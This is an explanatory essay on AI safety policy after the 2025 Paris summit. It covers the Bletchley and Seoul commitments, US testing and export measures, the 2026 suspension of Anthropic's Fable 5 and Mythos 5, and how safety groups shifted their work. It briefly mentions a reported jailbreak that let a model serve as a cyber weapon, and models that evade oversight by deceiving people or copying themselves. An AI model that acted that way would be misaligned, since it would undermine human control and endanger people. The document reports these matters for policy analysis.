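# AI safety policy work in allied countries after the US retreat of 2025

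## The Paris summit and the question it left for US allies

AI safety policy deals with the severe harms that advanced artificial intelligence could cause, for example by helping people build biological weapons or by escaping human control. From late 2023, governments worked on these risks together through a series of international summits, with the United States in a leading role. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance told other governments that the new Trump administration had different priorities, and the United States stopped leading the work. Many organisations concerned with the risks then gave more attention to the European Union, the United Kingdom, international scientific networks and governments in Asia.

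An allied venue is any government or intergovernmental body outside the US and China through which these organisations try to influence AI policy, whether or not it has a treaty with the US. Allied venues differ widely in what they can require of a company, but all are at a disadvantage because most of the companies that build the most capable AI are headquartered in the US.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

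A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the label moves to newer systems as they overtake older ones. These models are general-purpose, which means a single system can write software, answer questions about virology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers train a model on enormous quantities of data rather than programming each ability, and then test it to find out what it can do. This is why outside tests are so prominent in the policy debate.

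Training at this level takes vast numbers of specialised chips, a small pool of experienced researchers and investors willing to pay for both. Vance emphasised the American advantage in his Paris speech. He listed chip design, algorithms and applications as things the US already has, and predicted that the US would receive over half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028 (Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks*, 2025). He had every reason to promote his own country, but his claim is consistent with the list of leading frontier developers, the companies that train these models. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind has its head office in London but belongs to Google. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, also train capable models. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea are middle powers in this field,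 meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not host the leading developers, if Google DeepMind is counted as American.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, and the EU signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which was not legally binding. They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write policies to address them, which could differ by country.

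On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies discussed testing. China was not included this time, and Mistral was the only company that was neither American nor American-owned. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that testers should examine models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. Governments would ensure that outside bodies evaluated the frontier models "developed within their countries", under their own laws, and would share results where they safely could with countries where the model was to go on sale. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body for this kind of testing, as its contribution.

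That division of labour gave the US the largest role, because most of the models came from there. The participants added that it did not reduce governments' responsibility to protect their own citizens in countries where companies *deploy* models. A country with no frontier developer could therefore still claim a say on the ground that its people use the models.

The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced three government texts, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation among AI safety institutes and planned an international network for AI safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer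 added safeguards. Their examples were a model that gives meaningful help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Chinese officials joined the discussions, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) does not list China as a signatory.

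At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, describing its safeguards, and explaining what it would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. Governments had a role in advising on thresholds or receiving confidential details, but this mostly meant "home governments", defined as those of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Nine of the sixteen companies had their headquarters in the United States.

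### The change of theme in Paris

France took on the next summit, made India co-host and renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Bletchley had admitted about 100 people from 30 countries. In *France's AI Action Summit* (2025), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli counts more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries in Paris. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists the programme's five themes as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

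Work on extreme risks continued on the margins of the summit. A week before the summit, about a hundred experts had released the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that the organisers put discussion of the report in a back room, and that researchers and companies presented security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Many of the companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, according to CSIS, but none presented one at the summit itself. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

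Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, defended this choice by arguing that Bletchley had been too narrow and that AI's effects on jobs, energy use and poorer countries deserved attention from heads of government. She thought companies had already made plenty of safety commitments, which now needed to be made to fit together. *Leaked* (2025), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes her dismissing the gravest risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Her case for a wider agenda is stronger than her dismissal of those risks. A summit can reasonably take on labour and energy, and many researchers had complained that Bletchley ignored harms already under way. But work on the safety report and the Seoul thresholds was already under way and due in Paris, and the hosts could have widened the agenda without dropping it.

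France made these choices before Vance arrived, and European leaders were also changing course for their own reasons. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Macron told the audience that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". He still defended regulation as a condition of public trust. So when the US gave up its leadership, some of the governments that might have filled the gap were less interested in doing so.

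### Vance's speech and the declaration

In his speech on 11 February, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. People remembered his line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025); he said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would pursue growth that benefits workers.

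Later in the speech, Vance said that some allied governments were reportedly thinking of "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He named two EU laws as burdens: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. He also offered partnership to countries whose rules encourage AI. Vance thus announced that Washington would not lead on safety and warned other governments against regulating American companies in its place. He left without hearing the next speaker, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

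About 60 countries and international bodies signed the summit's closing statement, including China, India, Japan and South Korea. CSIS counts 61 signatories, while the list from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The US, the UK, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Canadian list. The signatories called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and planned other observatories to track its effects on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement contains nothing on thresholds for severe risk, which ministers had hoped to have ready by then.

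Britain and the US refused to sign for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on "harder questions around national security" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, 2025). Downing Street denied following Washington and told reporters it was "not aware of the US reasons" (Irish Examiner, *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC he found it hard to identify what in the statement the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it would keep open the chance to work closely with American partners. The government may have had both its stated reasons and a wish to stay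 close to Washington. Within days it also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The US gave no specific reason for declining to sign the summit statement, as Davies (2025) noted in *Devoid of any meaning*. Press reports said American negotiators had objected to any mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The statement did not mention existential risk, but it did mention the environment and the UN, along with inclusivity and gender equality. A dispute over safety is therefore a poor explanation for the refusal, especially since the statement placed almost no demands on frontier developers.

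### How safety organisations and companies reacted

Safety organisations began attacking the statement before the summit opened, when the newsletter Transformer published a leaked draft. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a governance non-profit, was milder. He saw promise in the energy observatory and the public-interest platform but wanted more on systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign. Its president, Max Tegmark, later blamed the refusals on the weakness of the text, which fits Britain's explanation much better than the reported American one. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, told Transformer that the failure to address catastrophic risk was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", and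 the newsletter repeated the remark in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* (2025).

AI companies reacted differently to the summit. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that Sundar Pichai of Google said the biggest risk could be missing out, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI noticed a "very different energy" from the earlier summits. OpenAI executives added that government leaders in private meetings cared more about getting data centres built than about safety. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Going further than most companies had, it argued that governments should enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans and help outside evaluators measure the worst risks, "for developers building in their countries". Like the Bletchley testing scheme, this proposal would give the main role to the US government.

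Others welcomed the move away from AI safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* (2025) praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary, European-style regulation. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argued that politicians had adopted the phrase "AI safety" for its vagueness, because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction and afraid to dismiss them. Kak and Myers West of AI Now, a US institute critical of the industry's power, objected instead that the supposed arms race was favouring a handful of companies over the public interest.

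European analysts disagreed about what to do next. Torchio wanted Europe to keep enforcing its own laws and stay engaged in the summits. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that cooperation on frontier AI "realistically needs US buy-in". He recommended focusing on security threats from the most advanced models, which he thought the Trump administration would accept more easily than broad regulation. Amit Elazari of the policy firm OpenPolicy, who welcomed Vance's speech, gave that idea some support. She told CyberScoop for *In Paris, U.S. signals shift from AI safety to deregulation* (2025) that safety measures still had a place in American policy where they served national security. The two recommendations depend on opposite assumptions about how much an ally can achieve while Washington stands aside or objects.

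### Six functions and three kinds of substitution

To compare those guesses with events, it helps to break "leadership on AI safety" into the jobs that a US federal government could do. There are six:

1. Make developers disclose. A government can require a company to publish or hand over its safety plans, test results and reports of serious incidents. The Seoul companies promised transparency but kept the right to withhold sensitive commercial information.
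2. Test models before release. In pre-release testing an outside body examines a model before customers can use it. The testers need access to the model and enough time for the results to affect the decision.
3. Stop or delay a release. A test changes little if the developer can ignore a bad result.
4. Oversee internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before any release or without one. A model that writes the company's code or runs its research can cause harm, or escape control, without ever going on sale.
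5. Fund and publish shared science, so that governments can judge risks without relying on what companies tell them.
6. Negotiate limits with other powers, China above all. A government can credibly offer restraint only on behalf of companies that it is able to restrain.

The comparison is with the powers the US government could have if Congress and the president chose, because the companies' head offices, staff and many of their data centres are in the United States. It never held all of these powers in full, even before 2025.

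Substitution means that an allied venue performs one of these functions in place of the US government. It is full when the result is about as good as if the US had acted. Allies are most likely to achieve this with disclosure, because Americans can also read a safety plan that a company publishes to comply with a European law. Substitution is partial when the ally covers only some companies, some risks or its own territory. A country that bars a dangerous model from its market protects some of its residents from some misuse, but the developer continues to sell the model elsewhere and use it internally. Substitution is provisional when the ally keeps a function going until the US takes it up. For example, an allied institute might develop a test that a later US regulator adopts. If the US never takes up the function, the only benefit is whatever the ally's work achieved on its own.

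The other distinction is between legal authority and consent. A government has authority over a company when the law lets it demand documents, order changes or impose fines. A government depends on consent when the company may legally refuse, set conditions or withdraw. The Seoul commitments rest entirely on consent. The work of the first safety institutes also depended on consent, because they could test models and advise governments but, as Torchio points out, could not regulate.

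When testing relies on consent, companies may show a trusted institute more than any statute would require, and sooner, because neither side has to argue over what the law covers. But a developer has most reason to refuse when a test might delay an important product or expose a serious fault, which is when the public most needs the result. Legal authority has gaps too, because an ally's law normally reaches a foreign developer through its local sales, offices and customers. A regulator in Brussels or London can therefore threaten a company's revenue far more easily than it can inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. Using that threat also has political consequences, as Vance had warned.

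## What the US government gave up and what it took back

A government can set rules for AI developers, test their models, and lead other governments. "Retreat" is a fair word for the change Vance announced in Paris, but it doesn't distinguish among these three roles. The Trump administration dropped the main federal rules on its first day in office and stopped leading other governments within a month, but it never stopped testing models. In June 2026, it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models worldwide for 18 days. No earlier US government is known to have taken such a step against an AI company.

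### Rules for developers

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order was the closest thing the US had to federal regulation of frontier developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct strategic industries. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and hand over the results of their safety tests.

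Biden's order required AI developers to report information to the government, but it gave officials no power to delay a release or block a dangerous model. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports routine but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. Trump therefore gave up compulsory disclosure while it was still at an early stage.

The administration later opposed rules made by other governments. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes a December 2025 order on pre-empting state AI laws, which means using federal authority to displace them. A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. His officials also pressured the EU over its rules.

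### Testing under a new name

The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the standards agency NIST, tested models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before and after release. Those agreements did not depend on the executive order that Trump revoked.

The vocabulary changed first. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to outside scientists working with the institute. It had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", one of Vance's themes in Paris.

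In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security", but most of the work he left the centre concerned national security. According to NIST (2025), it would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists its tasks, which included identifying capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The centre would also assess foreign AI systems and run evaluations with defence and intelligence agencies.

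MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours safeguards on AI, described the new mission as the institute's "core mission under a new name". That is about right for deliberate misuse, but the new mission does not separately address loss of human control, the other danger named at Bletchley.

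The *AI Action Plan* that the White House published in July 2025 kept CAISI's testing role. It called for the centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with the developers, and to examine Chinese models for hidden flaws and political slant. It also backed research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on keeping AI systems under control. This brought loss of control back as a research topic but placed no duty on companies.

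By May 2026 CAISI had testing agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that the US government had not retreated from testing. But the developers took part voluntarily, and these figures do not show whether any evaluation led a developer to delay or change a release.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, according to a Reuters report in TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some had still not done so by December. CAISI became CAISSI but kept its role as industry's point of contact, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

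A more serious change was in who ran the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to the president's science and cyber advisers, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both advisers to co-manage the centre. In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) found that White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report to them informally. Closer ties to the White House may make it easier for the government to act on a worrying test result, but they also give outsiders, including allied governments, less reason to treat the centre's findings as purely technical.

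### Leadership abroad

Lutnick also directed CAISI to represent the US against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". At Bletchley and Seoul, American officials had helped to write common expectations for developers. Their successors were now told to resist some of the rules that might follow. The Action Plan went further. It aimed to get allies to buy American AI, and criticised international bodies for promoting heavy regulation and vague codes of conduct.

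The administration did not reverse this when it became more active at home. Its main 2026 order on frontier models gives allied governments no role in testing the models or receiving the results.

### A voluntary scheme for early access

Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave security agencies and the Treasury 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which officials help to choose. The aim is for organisations such as banks and utilities to find and repair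 weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same tool.

The scheme covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. It is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Even this much had been hard to agree on. In late May, the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). That draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

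CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore could not see what the government tested for or which results would concern it. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for basing AI decisions on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

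### The recall of Fable 5

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his commerce secretary, Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter ordering restrictions on two of its models. Anthropic had put one of them, the new Fable 5, on general sale that week. It supplied the other, Mythos 5, only to selected users. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. From then on, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even a foreign employee in its American offices. The company could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

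The directive was closer to a product recall than to the stopped release that press accounts sometimes describe, since customers were already using Fable 5. The government had also had a chance to object earlier. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials, the UK's AISI and private firms had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

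The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the model was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the account of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, alongside the company's. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that no company could release a new frontier model under that standard.

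It remained unclear who had assessed the risk. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told members of a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When they asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He added that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the letter through the usual process, and that the law did not require them to.

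#### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter's legal basis was new. Lutnick cited a 2018 statute that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of Britain, Japan and Canada.

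The harder legal problem was whether using a model counts as an export. A customer types a request and receives an answer while the model stays on the company's computers. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access because existing law seemed not to cover it.

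The government had two possible replies. One was for Commerce to argue that access to a model gives the technology away, because foreign laboratories can train a copy on large numbers of the model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing access to showing a foreigner the compiled form of a program, which export rules do not treat as an export even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the original code.

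Rozenshtein, who found the government's authority plausible, suggested a different argument, that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all answers only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was in dispute. The letter also applied to named models rather than to any kind of answer. The government's case looks weak on the text of the rules, though a court might still defer to it on a matter of national security. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce dropped the controls a week later.

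#### How the ban ended

On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious use and cooperate on protocols for its future models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also promised to show new frontier models to federal testers before release. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back. The reported terms do not mention a specific repair to Fable 5, so it is unclear whether the danger had passed or had been smaller than Sacks claimed.

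OpenAI made a similar concession without an order. It limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

Testing is still voluntary, but since June developers have decided whether to submit a model knowing that Commerce can cut off their foreign customers within hours. When Ami Bera, a Democrat on the House committee, asked what would happen if the next company refused to cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

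The episode showed allied governments that Washington could stop the sale of a frontier model everywhere, which no ally could do to an American company. But Washington did so by barring foreigners' access. American citizens lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and the company's American staff could lawfully keep using both models internally. As worded, the ban also covered the British officials who had just helped test the safeguards. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

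### Promises from companies and bills in Congress

The administration next sought voluntary safety commitments from the whole industry. Trump published them on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

The text had no deadlines, so in December the companies agreed on some with a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for an independent board committee to meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing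 their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies had promised much the same kind of self-restraint in Seoul, but the White House now has dates to check them against and has shown that it can punish a company it is unhappy with.

Three proposals in Congress would write federal oversight into law, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

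- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

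The SAFE AI Act comes closest to overseeing internal deployment, which neither Biden's order nor Trump's covered. Its prospects are uncertain because it is still a draft and because sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Members of both parties have shown some interest in clearer rules. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained about policymaking through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

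### Safety abandoned or safety redefined

Washington retreated from AI safety in 2025, but it does not seem to have lost interest in dangerous capabilities. Trump ended compulsory reporting, NIST removed the word "safety" from its instructions to scientists, and American diplomats stopped promoting common thresholds for severe risk. Yet the same administration kept a testing centre, assigned it to study biological and chemical weapons, and later pressed companies to hire safety auditors. It also risked a fight with one of the country's most valuable AI companies over a jailbreak.

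The other reading is that the administration recast safety as national security. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, takes this view. It explains most of what happened in 2026, including why cyber capabilities got a formal process while fairness disappeared, and why the NSA decides which models count.

It explains the treatment of Anthropic less well. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, was one of several writers to raise the suspicion of retaliation.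 The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were not concerned only with Anthropic, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. Security fears and a grudge may both have influenced the decision, but the government published no standard for it, so nobody outside the government can tell how much each mattered.

The September accord is also hard to explain under the security reading, because in it companies promised board reviews and internal safety teams. These are ordinary corporate safety measures, which suggests that by late 2026 the administration's concerns had spread beyond foreign attackers.

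"Retreat" therefore describes American diplomacy, and also federal rule-making in 2025. The word is wrong for testing and out of date for the government's power to stop a model. Allies would still have trouble relying on that power, because Washington has shown that it can act but has not committed to act on any particular danger, or to tell its allies when it finds one.

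## How safety organisations and funders redirected their work

More than a year before the recall of Fable 5, when Washington seemed to have lost interest in AI safety, safety organisations had to choose where to put their people and money. Several did more with allied governments after the Paris summit, but few seem to have done less in Washington, and some also expanded there. On the public evidence, only a small part of the new work abroad came from redirection, meaning a shift of staff, money or advocacy from US federal policy to allied venues.

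### What would show that work had moved

The organisations and funders described below have published some evidence that they redirected their work, such as a new post, a grant for work with a particular government, or a director's statement about where the next opportunity lies. The clearest sign would be a swap, such as an organisation closing a post in Washington and opening one in Brussels, or a funder cutting its American policy grants to pay for European ones, but none of them appears to have made one.

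This kind of evidence can overstate how much work moved abroad, because the whole field was growing. Donors were giving AI safety far more money each year, so a group could hire in London without cutting its work in Washington. Groups that had lost hope in Congress could also lobby US states such as California instead of foreign governments.

Changing labels can also make existing kinds of work look like part of a new trend. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, a copy of a grant record, shows that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gave this Canadian think tank $300,000 in July 2024. The money was for a project on international cooperation against global-scale AI risks. Two years later, a funder might well have called the same project "middle-power" work.

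The public record may also miss some shifts. In his early 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht wrote that some groups had turned to helping their own countries with AI strategy but "often operate quietly" and avoid association with the rest of the safety movement. He named none of them, so this evidence is anecdotal. He also thought the change had not yet reached the big funders or the training programmes that bring people into the field, and the published figures mostly support this.

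### European groups that were already in place

Much of the European work began before the American retreat. In 2024 Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, gave $733,000 to six European civil society organisations as emergency support for work on the EU's AI Act. It also gave $150,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, for advice on AI and biosecurity policy. The AI Act gave donors a reason to fund European work regardless of what happened in Washington.

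Shortly after the Paris summit, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on how companies manage AI risk, argued in a RUSI commentary that Europe offered a way out of an "AI safety winter". They liked the first drafts of the EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, and on which many outside experts were commenting. They also thought Britain might defend what governments had begun at Bletchley, since it was still paying for its AI Security Institute (AISI) and had refused to sign the Paris statement. They proposed a UK-EU "risk management bloc", but admitted that the two could not solve international governance alone.

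This was a direct response to Paris, but SaferAI was already European and did not have to shift its work away from Washington. SaferAI's view of Britain also looks generous in hindsight. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, warned in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that political support for Britain's safety institutions had weakened under the current government, and that what took years to build "could be dismantled quickly". It gave CLTR $100,000 to help prevent this.

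CLTR had spent several years advising senior officials directly. It is using the new money to build its capacity to campaign publicly, through large opinion polls, a newsroom and shared messages with other safety groups. The newsroom has already placed stories in The Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian. Founders Pledge reasoned that defending the institutions now would cost much less than rebuilding them later. CLTR is still trying to influence the same government, and the threat it is responding to comes from British politics.

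The evidence is thinner for The Future Society, the non-profit whose Nicolas Moës had wanted the Paris text to include more on systemic risks. Its *Press Room* lists coverage from autumn 2025 of the EU's rules for powerful models and of a call at the United Nations for "red lines", things that no AI system should be allowed to do. A list of press coverage doesn't show how The Future Society divides its staff among governments, or whether it would have worked differently had Washington stayed involved.

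### ControlAI's expansion from London to Washington

ControlAI began with British legislators and then expanded to the United States, the opposite of what one would expect if safety organisations were generally leaving Washington. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the group's head, Andrea Miotti (2026), called the British campaign a "proof of concept" for other countries. The group wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which it believes could cause human extinction. It hopes to build a coalition of superpowers and middle powers, with allied countries joining the United States rather than replacing it. The coalition would enforce the ban through inspections and sanctions, much as states have done with nuclear weapons.

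ControlAI began its American work in mid-2025, a few months after Vance's speech, and has since briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices, with a team that had numbered fewer than 15 people. Miotti planned to expand "significantly" in the US and to set up in every other G7 country.

ControlAI had one employee each in Canada and Germany. Miotti reported that the number of lawmakers briefed in the two countries had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. The Canadian employee, Samuel Buteau, had been a safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026, according to ControlAI. Briefing legislators evidently takes few staff, and a small group can start doing it in a new country quickly. But the totals only measure meetings, and a lawmaker who accepts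 a meeting may do nothing afterwards.

ControlAI's work in Germany was new. It first entered the German parliament's lobby register on 19 January 2026, listing an address in Washington, and reported no spending or staff time on lobbying in Germany for 2025 (Bundestag, 2026). This official record is better evidence than most because it doesn't come from a report written partly to attract donors. It shows that ControlAI added work in an allied country, though not at the expense of work in the US.

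Miotti also credits ControlAI with bringing about a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The witnesses in Ottawa included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two leaders of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. Their testimony is only anecdotal evidence that the institute has shifted its work, because a day before a committee takes little effort and shows almost nothing about where the institute spends the rest of its year.

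### Organisations that stayed with Washington

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) increased its work in Washington in 2025, although as a British research organisation it could have turned away from the city more easily than most. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people that year, and it opened a new office in London, ran its first fellowship in Washington and expanded its research for US policymakers. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, named a larger presence in Washington as one of the main plans for 2026.

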